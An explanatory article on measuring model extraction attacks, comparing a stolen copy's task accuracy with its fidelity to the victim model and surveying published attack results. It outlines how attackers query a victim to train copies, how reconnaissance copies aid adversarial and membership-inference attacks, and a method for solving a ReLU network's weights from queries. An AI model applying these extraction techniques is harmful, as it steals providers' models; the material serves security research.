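# Measuring Model Extraction: Stolen Functionality and Fidelity to the Victim

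## What do functionality and fidelity mean in model extraction?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack in which someone without access to a machine-learning model's internals builds a copy of it from its outputs. The model under attack is called the victim. A company that sells access to a model over the internet normally keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) secret, because it has paid for the data, computing and expertise behind them. But any customer can record the model's inputs and outputs and train another model on them.

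Extraction also happens outside research. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude and improve their own models. They used distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs also routinely and legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new countermeasures have since cut the data harvested this way by around 90 to 99%.

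Those figures measure how much material was taken. To measure how good a copy the material makes, researchers usually compute two scores. One is the copy's performance on the task, measured against ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the victim. Some papers call this the stolen functionality. The other is fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same output as the victim on the same inputs, whether the victim is right or wrong.

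### From queries to a copy

MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the usual method. The attacker queries the victim model repeatedly, collects its outputs into a dataset, and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline.

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, followed this recipe with an attack named Knockoff Nets. One victim was a classifier that names the digit in street-view photographs of house numbers. They assumed an attacker who has no such photographs, so they queried the victim with everyday pictures from ImageNet, a public image collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For every picture the victim returned ten probabilities, one per digit. These carry information about the function the victim computes, even though they are meaningless as a description of, for example, a dog.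 They then trained a network of a different design on the pictures and the probabilities. After 50,000 queries the copy named 84.29% of the digits in the test photographs correctly, compared with 96.14% for the victim, although the attack gave it no labelled house numbers to train on.

The ten probabilities together form a soft label. A service that returns only the top class gives a hard label, which contains less information. The attacker learns that the victim's top class was 3, but not whether 8 was a close second. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, also counts explanations as a type of output. An explanation highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the answer.

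The query budget is the maximum number of inputs the attacker may send. Queries cost money where the provider charges for each one, and sending many makes detection more likely (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020, *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*). Budgets vary widely between attacks. In *DivQAT*, Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025) allowed Knockoff Nets 50,000 queries and gave 20 million to each of two attacks that generate their own query images. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. On the house numbers, the copy's accuracy was 57.17% with 15,000 queries and 71.65% with 25,000, so the climb to 84.29% came from more queries, not a better method. Oliynyk and colleagues note that an attack may stop improving well before it has used its budget, and that papers often confuse the budget with the number of queries an attack needs.

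Some attacks solve for the victim's weights instead of training a copy. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes attacks that treat the victim's outputs as a system of equations with the weights as unknowns. These attacks need one to four queries per weight, but the attacker has to know the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its parts). The same two scores apply however the attacker makes the copy.

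### The two formulas

For a classifier, researchers compute both scores on a held-out test set, a collection of inputs that neither the victim nor the copy met in training. With N test inputs x and their correct answers y, the formulas are:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[copy(x) = y]

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ 1[copy(x) = victim(x)]

The sum runs over the test inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each score is therefore the share of test inputs on which the two sides match.

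Fidelity is in effect accuracy measured against the victim's answers instead of the true ones. Suppose the victim reads a photographed 7 as a 1. A copy that also answers 1 gains fidelity but loses accuracy, one that answers 7 does the reverse, and one that answers 4 gains neither. The house-number copy had a fidelity of 84.84%, barely half a point above its accuracy, because its victim was right 96% of the time and so made few mistakes for the copy to share or avoid. The two measures can differ more when the victim is less accurate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive training data, notes that a copy can have high fidelity to an inaccurate victim.

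The two formulas also need different data. Accuracy requires a correct answer for every test input, which often means paying people to label the inputs, but it requires no further queries to the victim once the copy exists. Fidelity requires the victim's answer to every test input but no correct answers, so Oliynyk and colleagues observe in their survey that one can compute it on any data from any distribution, even on inputs that have no right answer. A researcher who trained the victim can query it freely, but a real attacker has to check the copy with queries that could otherwise be used to train it.

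### Fidelity to what, and on which inputs?

The formula above is one case of a broader definition. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, the paper from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, define fidelity extraction as the search for a copy that maximises

Pr over x drawn from D of [S(copy(x), victim(x))]

Here D is the evaluation distribution, from which the inputs for the comparison are drawn, and S is a similarity function that compares two outputs. Jagielski and colleagues use only one S, which equals 1 if the copy and victim give the same top class and 0 otherwise. This S measures label agreement and reduces the general definition to the simple formula.

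The choices of D and S both change what a fidelity score means. A natural D is the kind of data the victim normally handles, but an attacker who plans to send the victim doctored images should care about agreement on doctored images, and a score on clean ones may not carry over. As for S, label agreement counts a victim that is 51% sure of its answer and a copy that is 99% sure of the same answer as a perfect match. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* instead computes R², a statistic for how closely one set of numbers tracks another, between the victim's outputs and the copy's at a fixed budget of 500 queries. This stretches the definition of fidelity slightly, because R² describes the whole set of outputs and is not an average over single inputs. An R² of 0.9 is not equivalent to 90% label agreement, and converting one into the other requires the underlying outputs. For some victims,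 such as certain image generators, the simple formula does not apply.

### Four goals, from hardest to easiest

Jagielski and colleagues rank what an attacker might aim for by how precise the copy has to be.

Exact extraction would give the attacker the same architecture and the same weights. They include it only as a limiting case, because for many networks it is impossible from inputs and outputs alone. The reason is simple algebra. A common type of artificial neuron computes max(0, w·x + b), where w and b are its incoming weights and its bias, and passes the result on multiplied by an outgoing weight a. Now double w and b and halve a. The neuron's contribution becomes

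(a/2) × max(0, 2w·x + 2b) = a × max(0, w·x + b)

which is what it was before. Any positive factor works as well as 2, so every such neuron alone gives infinitely many sets of weights with identical behaviour. One can also reorder the neurons within a layer, provided their connections move with them: a layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders. Or one can add a dead neuron that never contributes to the output. No query can tell these versions apart, and the most an attacker can learn is which family of indistinguishable networks the victim belongs to.

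Functional equivalence is the hardest remaining goal. The copy must return the same output as the victim on every possible input, including inputs that would never occur in practice, but its weights may differ. Its fidelity is therefore 1 for any choice of D and S. A test set cannot establish functional equivalence because it covers only some of the inputs. Having the weights of both networks does not always help either. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

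Fidelity extraction requires the copy to agree with the victim only on inputs from one chosen distribution. This is much easier than agreeing on every possible input, because realistic inputs are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Even so, copies trained on the victim's answers fell short of full agreement in the reported experiments.

The last type is task accuracy extraction, in which the copy must match or exceed the victim's accuracy but need not repeat any of the victim's mistakes.

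A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity, and a copy with perfect fidelity on the task's own data has the same accuracy as the victim. But a copy that is more accurate than the victim must disagree with it on some inputs. If the victim makes mistakes, an attacker who fully achieves the easiest goal, accuracy, therefore can't also achieve the harder goal of perfect fidelity, and has to know which of the two matters.

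### Who wants which score

Whether an attacker wants accuracy or fidelity depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service or to make money from the copy, so the copy needs to be accurate but doesn't need to reproduce the victim's errors. The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists avoiding daily usage caps as another reason to want a private copy. By Jagielski and Papernot's distinction, the campaigns against Claude were theft, because the laboratories wanted its capabilities.

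An attacker whose goal is reconnaissance uses the copy to prepare another attack on the victim. One such attack uses adversarial inputs, which are altered very slightly to make a model change its answer. These are much easier to construct when the attacker can read the model's weights, so the attacker builds them on the copy and then sends them to the victim, hoping they fool it too. Another is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the victim's training data. Both attacks work better the more closely the copy resembles the victim, including in its mistakes.

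Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the difference with a drawing of crosses and dots that a line should separate. The victim's line misclassifies two crosses and two dots. A second, slightly different line classifies every point as the victim's does, including the four errors, so it has perfect fidelity on those points. A third line classifies every point correctly. A thief would prefer the third line because it makes no errors, while an attacker doing reconnaissance would prefer the second because it reproduces the victim's errors.

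Label agreement, however, is only a rough guide for reconnaissance. Membership inference uses the victim's confidence, which label agreement ignores, so an attacker planning it would do better with an S that compares probabilities. For adversarial inputs, a more direct measure is transferability, the share of inputs built to fool the copy that also fool the victim. But researchers have not agreed on how to compute it. Oliynyk and colleagues found twelve papers that report it with maximum alterations to an input ranging from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations generally make a high score easier to reach. Accuracy and fidelity have settled formulas, so researchers can compare them across attacks as long as the test data are the same and the attackers started with the same knowledge.

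### Words to watch

The phrase "stolen functionality" for ground-truth accuracy comes from work such as Khaled and colleagues' 2022 paper, which describes the copy's accuracy on the victim's test set as a measure of it. Their 2025 paper keeps the phrase but reports classification error (one minus accuracy) for stolen functionality and disagreement (one minus label agreement) for fidelity, both of which a defender wants to increase. The word "stolen" implies that the copy owes its accuracy to the victim, which the score does not measure.

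Other writers use "functionality" more broadly, to include fidelity. *RADEP* (2025), a paper on defences, measures "functionality stealing" by both test accuracy and fidelity. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines it as replicating the victim's performance with a substitute that gives consistent outputs. Fidelity also has several names. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues lists agreement, similarity, label prediction match and "extraction accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for test accuracy.

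"Functionally equivalent" is the most confusing term because its strict meaning is so demanding. Jagielski and colleagues require a copy's output to match the victim's on every input. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites their paper in its guide to attacks on AI, but describes a functionally equivalent model as one that differs from the original and achieves similar performance at the prediction task. Under NIST's wording, a copy could qualify while disagreeing with the victim on many inputs, provided it was right about as often.

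## How far can the two scores differ?

On the same test set, accuracy and fidelity can differ by at most the victim's error rate. When the victim classifies an item correctly, a copy that matches the victim also matches the true label, so the item counts towards both scores or neither. Only the victim's errors can separate the scores. The house-number victim misclassified 3.86% of the test photographs, so its copy's two scores could have differed by at most 3.86 percentage points.

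### A victim that gets 900 of 1,000 items right

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and the victim classifies 900 of them correctly. An exact imitator, which always gives the victim's answer, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A perfect classifier has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it disagrees with the victim on the 100 items the victim gets wrong.

Another copy also makes 100 mistakes, all on items the victim gets right. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as the imitator's, but its fidelity is 80% because it disagrees with the victim on 200 items (its own 100 mistakes and the victim's 100). A third copy gets exactly the same items wrong as the victim but always picks a different wrong class. For example, it labels a 7 as a 4 where the victim labels it as a 1. Its accuracy and fidelity are both 90%.

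| Copy | Accuracy | Fidelity | Both right | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitator | 90% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Errs on 100 other items | 90% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Errs on the victim's 100 items, with different answers | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Three of the copies have the same accuracy, but their fidelity ranges from 80% to 100%. Two have the same fidelity, but one makes no mistakes and the other makes 100. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether high-fidelity copies in real attacks also behave differently.

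### The highest and lowest possible fidelity

Once the two accuracies are known, fidelity has to fall within a certain range. Call the victim's accuracy a and the copy's accuracy b.

Fidelity is at most 1 − |a − b|. The two models disagree on every item that exactly one of them gets right, and these items make up at least |a − b| of the test set.

For the lower limit, the victim is wrong on a share 1 − a of the items and the copy on a share 1 − b. Even if these mistakes never fall on the same item, they affect no more than (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the test set. On everything else both models are right and therefore agree, which leaves at least a + b − 1. Together:

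max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Two models with 90% accuracy can have any fidelity from 80% to 100%, and the table contains both extremes. At 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 100%. At 99%, it is only 98% to 100%, so a reported fidelity of 98% would be the lowest possible score, even though it sounds impressive.

Jagielski and colleagues describe a conflict between accuracy and fidelity, and the upper limit also gives its size. Each percentage point by which the copy's accuracy exceeds the victim's lowers the copy's highest possible fidelity by one point.

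Raj and Varma (2025) report such a case in *Examining the Threat Landscape*. They attacked seven victims trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 5,000 queries and hard labels only. Their copy was a large image model already trained on 14 million other pictures. Against a victim with 81.96% accuracy, the copy reached 88.92% accuracy but only 77.85% fidelity. Given those two accuracies, fidelity could have been anywhere from 70.88% to 93.04%, so it was less than a third of the way up the range.

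*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives the same limits in terms of disagreement (one minus fidelity). It also describes a score for where a pair of models falls within those limits. The score makes pairs with different accuracies easier to compare, but it does not show how much agreement to expect from two unrelated models.

### Joint accuracy and shared mistakes

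Two models can agree by both being right or by both giving the same wrong answer. Fidelity is the sum of the two:

fidelity = joint accuracy + shared identical errors

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) introduced joint accuracy to the study of model extraction in *Attackers Can Do Better*. It is the share of items that the victim and the copy both classify correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a paper on compressed language models, calls the same quantity correctness agreement. It proves that, for two models with accuracies a and b, this quantity lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and the lower of the two accuracies. If both models are 90% accurate, they are both correct on at least 80% of items, so fidelity is at least 80%.

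Those points are poor evidence of imitation, because an exact imitator and a perfect classifier give the same answer on every item the victim gets right. Their answers differ only where the victim is wrong. In the table, the two have the same joint accuracy, and the whole difference in their fidelity comes from the 100 mistakes that the imitator repeats. The only part of fidelity that distinguishes imitation from competence is therefore the items on which the copy gives the same wrong answer as the victim.

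Low joint accuracy is still informative, because a copy that often misclassifies inputs the victim gets right is both a poor imitation and a poor classifier. High joint accuracy is ambiguous, but if a researcher also reports fidelity, readers can subtract joint accuracy from it to find the rate of shared errors.

### Agreement by coincidence

Two unrelated models agree on many items simply because both are often right. Suppose their mistakes are independent, so that whether one model errs on an item has no bearing on whether the other does. Both are then right with probability ab and both wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). If there are K classes and each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, two wrong answers coincide one time in K − 1. The expected agreement is:

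ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1)

For two models with 90% accuracy and ten classes, this is 0.81 + 0.01/9, or about 0.811. Almost all of it comes from cases where both models are correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline of this form to compare language models on multiple-choice questions, but replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability it gives to the correct option.

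A correction modelled on the statistic kappa removes the expected agreement and rescales what is left:

corrected fidelity = (fidelity − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The corrected score is 1 when the two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as independent models would. Suppose a victim and a copy, both with 90% accuracy, agree on 93.4% of items, a level some trained copies reach. If independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 81.1%, the corrected score is (0.934 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811), or about 0.65.

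Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa equals the share of copied answers when one classifier copies some of another's answers and draws the rest independently from the same distribution. By the same algebra, a copy would have a kappa of 0.65 here if it took the victim's answer on 65% of items and answered the others independently with 90% accuracy. A trained copy does not choose its answers this way, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

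One weakness of the correction is that a copy can score well above 0 without repeating any of the victim's mistakes. In the table, the perfect classifier scores 0, as it should, and the copy that errs on 100 other items scores slightly below 0. But the copy that errs on the victim's 100 items with different wrong answers scores 0.47. Independent models would fail on mostly different items, so failing on the same ones raises the score even when the answers differ, and the corrected score therefore cannot replace the count of shared identical errors.

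The scores are also hard to compare when accuracies differ or are very high. A copy that is much more or less accurate than its victim can't score 1, because the difference in accuracy limits its fidelity. If both models are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero, and if both are nearly perfect, a few items can change the score a lot. Klein and colleagues simulated a related kappa with a true value of 0.5 and found that 95% confidence intervals still spanned about 0.2 with 400 test items.

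Readers also have to check which kappa a paper uses:

- Cohen's kappa, the original version, bases expected agreement on how often each model predicts each class. If both models predict ten classes equally often, it expects only 10% agreement, and a fidelity of 0.934 becomes about 0.93 instead of 0.65. It corrects for blind guessing but not for competence.
- Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed to compare image classifiers with people, does allow for accuracy. But it records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. The copy that errs on the victim's 100 items with different answers would get a perfect 1.

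The choice of baseline can change how strong a result looks. Raj and Varma conclude that victims built on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to particular tasks) are easier to steal. Their main evidence is that the copy agreed with the largest such victim on 94.28% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 73.20% for a small conventional network. But the large victim was also far more accurate, at 97.61% compared with 80.74%. The formula above gives corrected scores of about 0.26 for the large victim and 0.18 for the small one. The large victim still scores higher, but the accuracies alone account for most of the 21-point gap in agreement.

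### Hard items break the independence assumption

The baseline of 0.811 is probably too low for real models. Some items, such as a blurred photograph or an ambiguous digit, are hard for almost every classifier, so even separately trained models tend to fail on the same ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

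Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. They apply it to language models that judge whether claims are true, but the algebra holds for any two classifiers. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' mistakes, then:

share both get wrong = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 1% of items. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.25, about the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' text answers, both are wrong on 3.25%. Joint accuracy rises by the same amount, from 81% to 83.25%, because when more mistakes fall on the same items, both models get more of the other items right. Fidelity therefore rises when the models find the same items hard, even if they never give the same wrong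 answer.

The baseline may be higher still. According to *Distributional Generalization* (2020), which includes experiments on CIFAR-10, some kinds of classifier trained on separate data agree about as often as each is right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would then agree on about 90% of items instead of 81.1%. With that baseline, a fidelity of 0.934 corrects to 0.34, roughly half the earlier 0.65. The earlier figure depends on one convenient assumption, and a baseline measured with a model that never saw the victim's answers would be more convincing.

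Models can make identical mistakes without copying each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, including pairs from different companies. The assumption that mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes also fails, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

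So identical errors are evidence of imitation only when two models share more of them than unrelated models do. One pair in the same data shared far more. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. This suggests a common cause, but we can't tell from the figure whether one model learned from the other or both drew on the same source.

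### Why a more accurate victim is easier to match

Oliynyk and colleagues measured joint accuracy and shared errors in actual attacks. They trained three victims on CIFAR-10. SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million weights, reached 91.76% accuracy. The other two used ResNet-34, a larger network with about 21 million weights. One was trained from scratch and reached 93.61%, while the other started from ImageNet weights and reached 97.14%.

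They then ran 180 attack configurations against each victim, varying the copy's design, the source and selection of the query images, and the query budget, from 1,000 to 45,000. The victims returned only hard labels. The table below shows the attacks in which the attacker knew the most. In these, the copy had the victim's architecture and was trained on the victim's labels for 45,000 of CIFAR-10's own training images. The last column shows the published figures after the correction for independent mistakes.

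| Victim | Victim accuracy | Copy accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where victim is right | Agreement where victim is wrong | Corrected fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 90.27% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 0.45 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 96.67% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 0.31 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 96.49% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 0.50 |

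The copies reproduced nearly all of the victims' correct answers but at most about half of their mistakes. A copy can reach a correct answer just by learning the task, but to reproduce a mistake it has to learn something peculiar to the victim.

This is why a better victim permits higher fidelity. Fidelity is a weighted average:

fidelity = a × (agreement where the victim is right) + (1 − a) × (agreement where it is wrong)

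As the victim's accuracy a rises, fidelity depends more on the answers that copies reproduce well. If the copy of the from-scratch ResNet-34 had kept its two agreement rates while the victim's accuracy rose to 97.14%, its fidelity would have risen from 93.50% to 96.23%. That accounts for most of the difference from the 96.84% that the copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34 achieved. By the same calculation, the victim's accuracy accounts for less than half of the difference in fidelity between the copies of SimpleNet and the pre-trained ResNet-34. The rest comes from higher agreement rates, and those two victims also differ in design and training.

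A copy with higher raw fidelity sometimes imitated its victim less closely. The copy of the from-scratch ResNet-34 had almost three points more fidelity than the SimpleNet copy, but it repeated a much smaller share of its victim's mistakes and had a lower corrected score. This is partly because it was three points more accurate than its victim, which capped its fidelity at 96.94%. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that it also mattered that this copy started from pre-trained weights and its victim did not. In the other two pairs, the copy and victim had the same kind of start.

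Fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy, since an exact imitator of a 90% accurate victim has 100% fidelity. They describe the victim's accuracy as a limiting factor because no copy with a matching architecture exceeded it, but in their own results a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached a fidelity of 91.95%, just above the victim's accuracy of 91.76%. This happens whenever the mistakes a copy shares with the victim outnumber the copy's mistakes on items the victim gets right. Here, the two kinds of mistakes made up 1.60% and 1.41% of the test set. Such cases are rare because copies learn the victim's mistakes so poorly.

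The advantage of attacking an accurate victim also depends on how good the copy is at the task. In another set of attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues trained SimpleNet copies from scratch on 45,000 pictures from an image generator. Fidelity was about 68% for each of the two less accurate victims but only 51.01% for the most accurate one. That last copy reproduced at most 53% of its victim's correct answers, so it gained little from the victim's higher accuracy.

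## Why does a trained copy fall short of full agreement?

A copy trained on the victim's answers can still differ from the victim because training is partly random and many different networks fit the same answers about equally well. More queries help, but even when two groups of researchers gave copies the victim's own training data, starting weights and settings, the copies disagreed with the victim on roughly one test input in twenty. An attacker can get closer with heavier training, or can solve for the victim's weights directly, though this has so far worked only under strong assumptions.

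### More queries raise both scores

Jagielski and colleagues measured how accuracy and fidelity change with the query budget. They trained one victim on CIFAR-10, which reached 95.75% accuracy, and another on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, which reached 97.36%. The attacker had the victim's training images but not their labels, and could ask the victim to label 250, 1,000 or 4,000 of them.

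Some copies were trained with full supervision, using only the images the victim had labelled. Others were trained with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that also uses the remaining images by guessing their labels. The table gives accuracy first and fidelity second.

| Task | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Supervised | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
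| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

Accuracy and fidelity rise together, and fidelity never exceeds accuracy by as much as one point. On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries beat supervised training with 4,000, so fidelity depends on the attacker's training method as well as the number of queries.

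Fidelity rises with more queries mostly because the copy classifies more images correctly. Fidelity minus accuracy equals the share of images on which the copy repeats the victim's mistake, minus the share on which it corrects that mistake. For MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries, the difference is 0.70 points. The victim misclassified 4.25% of the test images, so the copy can have repeated its mistakes on at most (4.25 + 0.70)/2, or about 2.5%, of the test images, which is 58% of the victim's mistakes. The same arithmetic at 250 queries implies that at least two thirds of the 5.2-point gain in fidelity from 250 to 4,000 queries came from images the victim classifies correctly.

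### The same answers can produce different copies

An attacker with an unlimited budget would still face the randomness of training. A network's weights start at random values, and its training examples arrive in random order. Graphics processors (GPUs) cause a little more variation because they may sum the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much randomness in training affects agreement, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, where the base accuracy was 90%. They labelled a dataset with the victim's answers and trained copies on it, repeating each run ten times. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Some copies shared the victim's seed for the starting weights, some its seed for the order of examples, some both and some neither. The researchers then measured agreement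 on ordinary test images, adversarial inputs built to fool the victim, and uniform random noise.

| Seeds shared with the victim | Test images | Adversarial inputs | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Order of examples only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Sharing both seeds raised agreement on test images by only 0.3 points. Sharing just one appeared to lower it, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. The effect of sharing both is clearer on adversarial inputs (6.5 points) and random noise (5.5 points), but agreement there is much lower to begin with. One explanation, from *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, is that queries constrain the copy only in the region they cover, leaving many near-equivalent networks consistent with the answers.

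The disagreements also cluster on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class. With their best measure of typicality, nearly all of 90 copies gave the same answer on the more typical half.

It is unclear what the 93.7% measures, because the paper describes it as agreement among the ten copies but reports it as fidelity, which would mean agreement with the victim. Copies trained with the same seeds differ only because of GPU variation. A copy also differs from the victim in its training labels, since it trains on the victim's answers and the victim trained on the original labels. The 93.7% is therefore weaker evidence about GPU rounding than it first appears, though under either reading the copies fall well short of full agreement.

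Averaging many copies should remove most of the disagreement caused by randomness in the copy. *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models* (Pape, Däubener and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The best method for CIFAR-10 combined six networks of different designs. Compared with the better of two single copies, it raised fidelity only from 85.18% to 86.96% for a small victim and from 93.72% to 94.09% for a large one. The other methods averaged variants of a single design, whose predictions were so similar that averaging changed little. Pape and colleagues suggest that the mixed designs did better because their predictions varied more. Averaging copies also can't remove the randomness in the victim's own training. That training could have produced many different models, and there is no particular reason for an average of copies to match the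 peculiarities of the one it did produce.

A few victims add randomness when they answer. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) includes a victim whose answers to the same input vary enough to limit any copy's agreement to 80.9% on CIFAR-10. But the copies in that experiment agreed with the victim only 23% to 38% of the time, so randomness was not the main obstacle.

### Is 93.4% a general limit?

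Jagielski and colleagues concluded that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity, but they tested only one small dataset, one training procedure and one set of queries. Xiao, Hu and colleagues later got a similar figure on different data in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025). They gave ActiveThief, an existing attack, the victim's architecture, starting weights, CIFAR training data and optimiser settings, and it reached 94.25% fidelity.

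The same researchers then showed that a different training procedure can do much better. Standard training aims at a network that performs the task, and they wanted one whose individual neurons match the victim's. They made three changes:

- They used some of the queries to estimate the victim's weights, and started the copy from those estimates.
- They made the copy five times as wide, so that more of its neurons would start close to one of the victim's.
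- They trained the finished copy further on all the answers collected.

The table shows the effect on three attacks, averaged over five trials. DFME and MAZE generate their own query images, while ActiveThief selects from real pictures.

| Task | Attack | Ordinary training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME | 58.63% | 94.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 71.47% | 96.50% |
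| Fashion-MNIST | ActiveThief | 78.07% | 86.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 91.35% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 68.82% | 82.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 83.54% | 87.86% |

The 96.50% agreement on Fashion-MNIST is about three points above the supposed limit of 93.4%, with a victim of about the same accuracy (89.88%). So that limit applied only to one way of training on one set of queries.

Trained copies usually learn a victim's mistakes poorly, but the CIFAR-10 copy reproduced most of them. The copy and its victim both had 90.13% accuracy, so they were both right on at most 90.13% of images. At least 8.86 points of the copy's 98.99% fidelity must therefore come from identical mistakes. The victim misclassified 9.87% of images, so the copy reproduced at least about 90% of its mistakes. The MixMatch copy reproduced at most 58% of its victim's mistakes.

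The attacker built this copy with a budget of 50 million queries on CIFAR-10, a thousand times the size of the training set, and the victim returned probabilities instead of hard labels. The modified training also took about 14 times as much computing time as ordinary training. The attacker did not need the victim's exact architecture, since a copy of a different depth reached 98.82% fidelity. Most of the gain came from width, which alone raised fidelity from 91.35% to 97.92%. ActiveThief, which used real pictures and a smaller query pool, stayed below 88% on both tasks.

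The published table has at least one error, probably a misprint. For a victim model that classifies house numbers with 94.30% accuracy, it lists a copy with 69.31% accuracy and 90.23% fidelity. With those accuracies, fidelity can be at most 75.01%. The CIFAR-10 figures above are consistent with one another.

Theory also suggests that deep networks may be hard to copy. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that the number of examples needed to learn a deep random network grows exponentially with its depth. The proof applies to methods that use the data only through noisy averages, including ordinary gradient-based training. But a random network hasn't been trained on any task, and trained networks may be much easier to imitate.

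### Solving for the weights

For some networks an attacker can avoid training altogether. Consider a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the max(0, w·x + b) type. Each of its outputs has the form

f(x) = Σ aᵢ × max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c

A neuron is either off and contributes nothing, or on and contributes a linear term. The network is therefore piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, the output follows straight segments joined at kinks, and each kink is a point where a neuron switches on or off. If the input moves in direction v, the slope at neuron i's kink changes by

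aᵢ × |wᵢ·v|

Comparing this change across directions gives the relative sizes of the neuron's incoming weights. Further queries determine the signs of these weights, and solving a system of linear equations then gives the output layer. The absolute scale of each neuron's weights remains unknown, but the copy behaves identically without it.

This method avoids the limits of training because it does not start from a random point or choose among networks that fit the answers about equally well. The measurements determine the network, apart from changes that do not affect its output. It also needs no data from the victim's task.

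Jagielski and colleagues applied this method to networks trained to read handwritten digits. Copies with up to 50,000 weights agreed with their victims on all 10,000 test images, and those with 100,000 weights disagreed on two. The method needed about 12 queries per weight, or about 150,000 for the smallest network. The same researchers used a similar number of queries to train a copy of an ImageNet classifier with 193 million weights.

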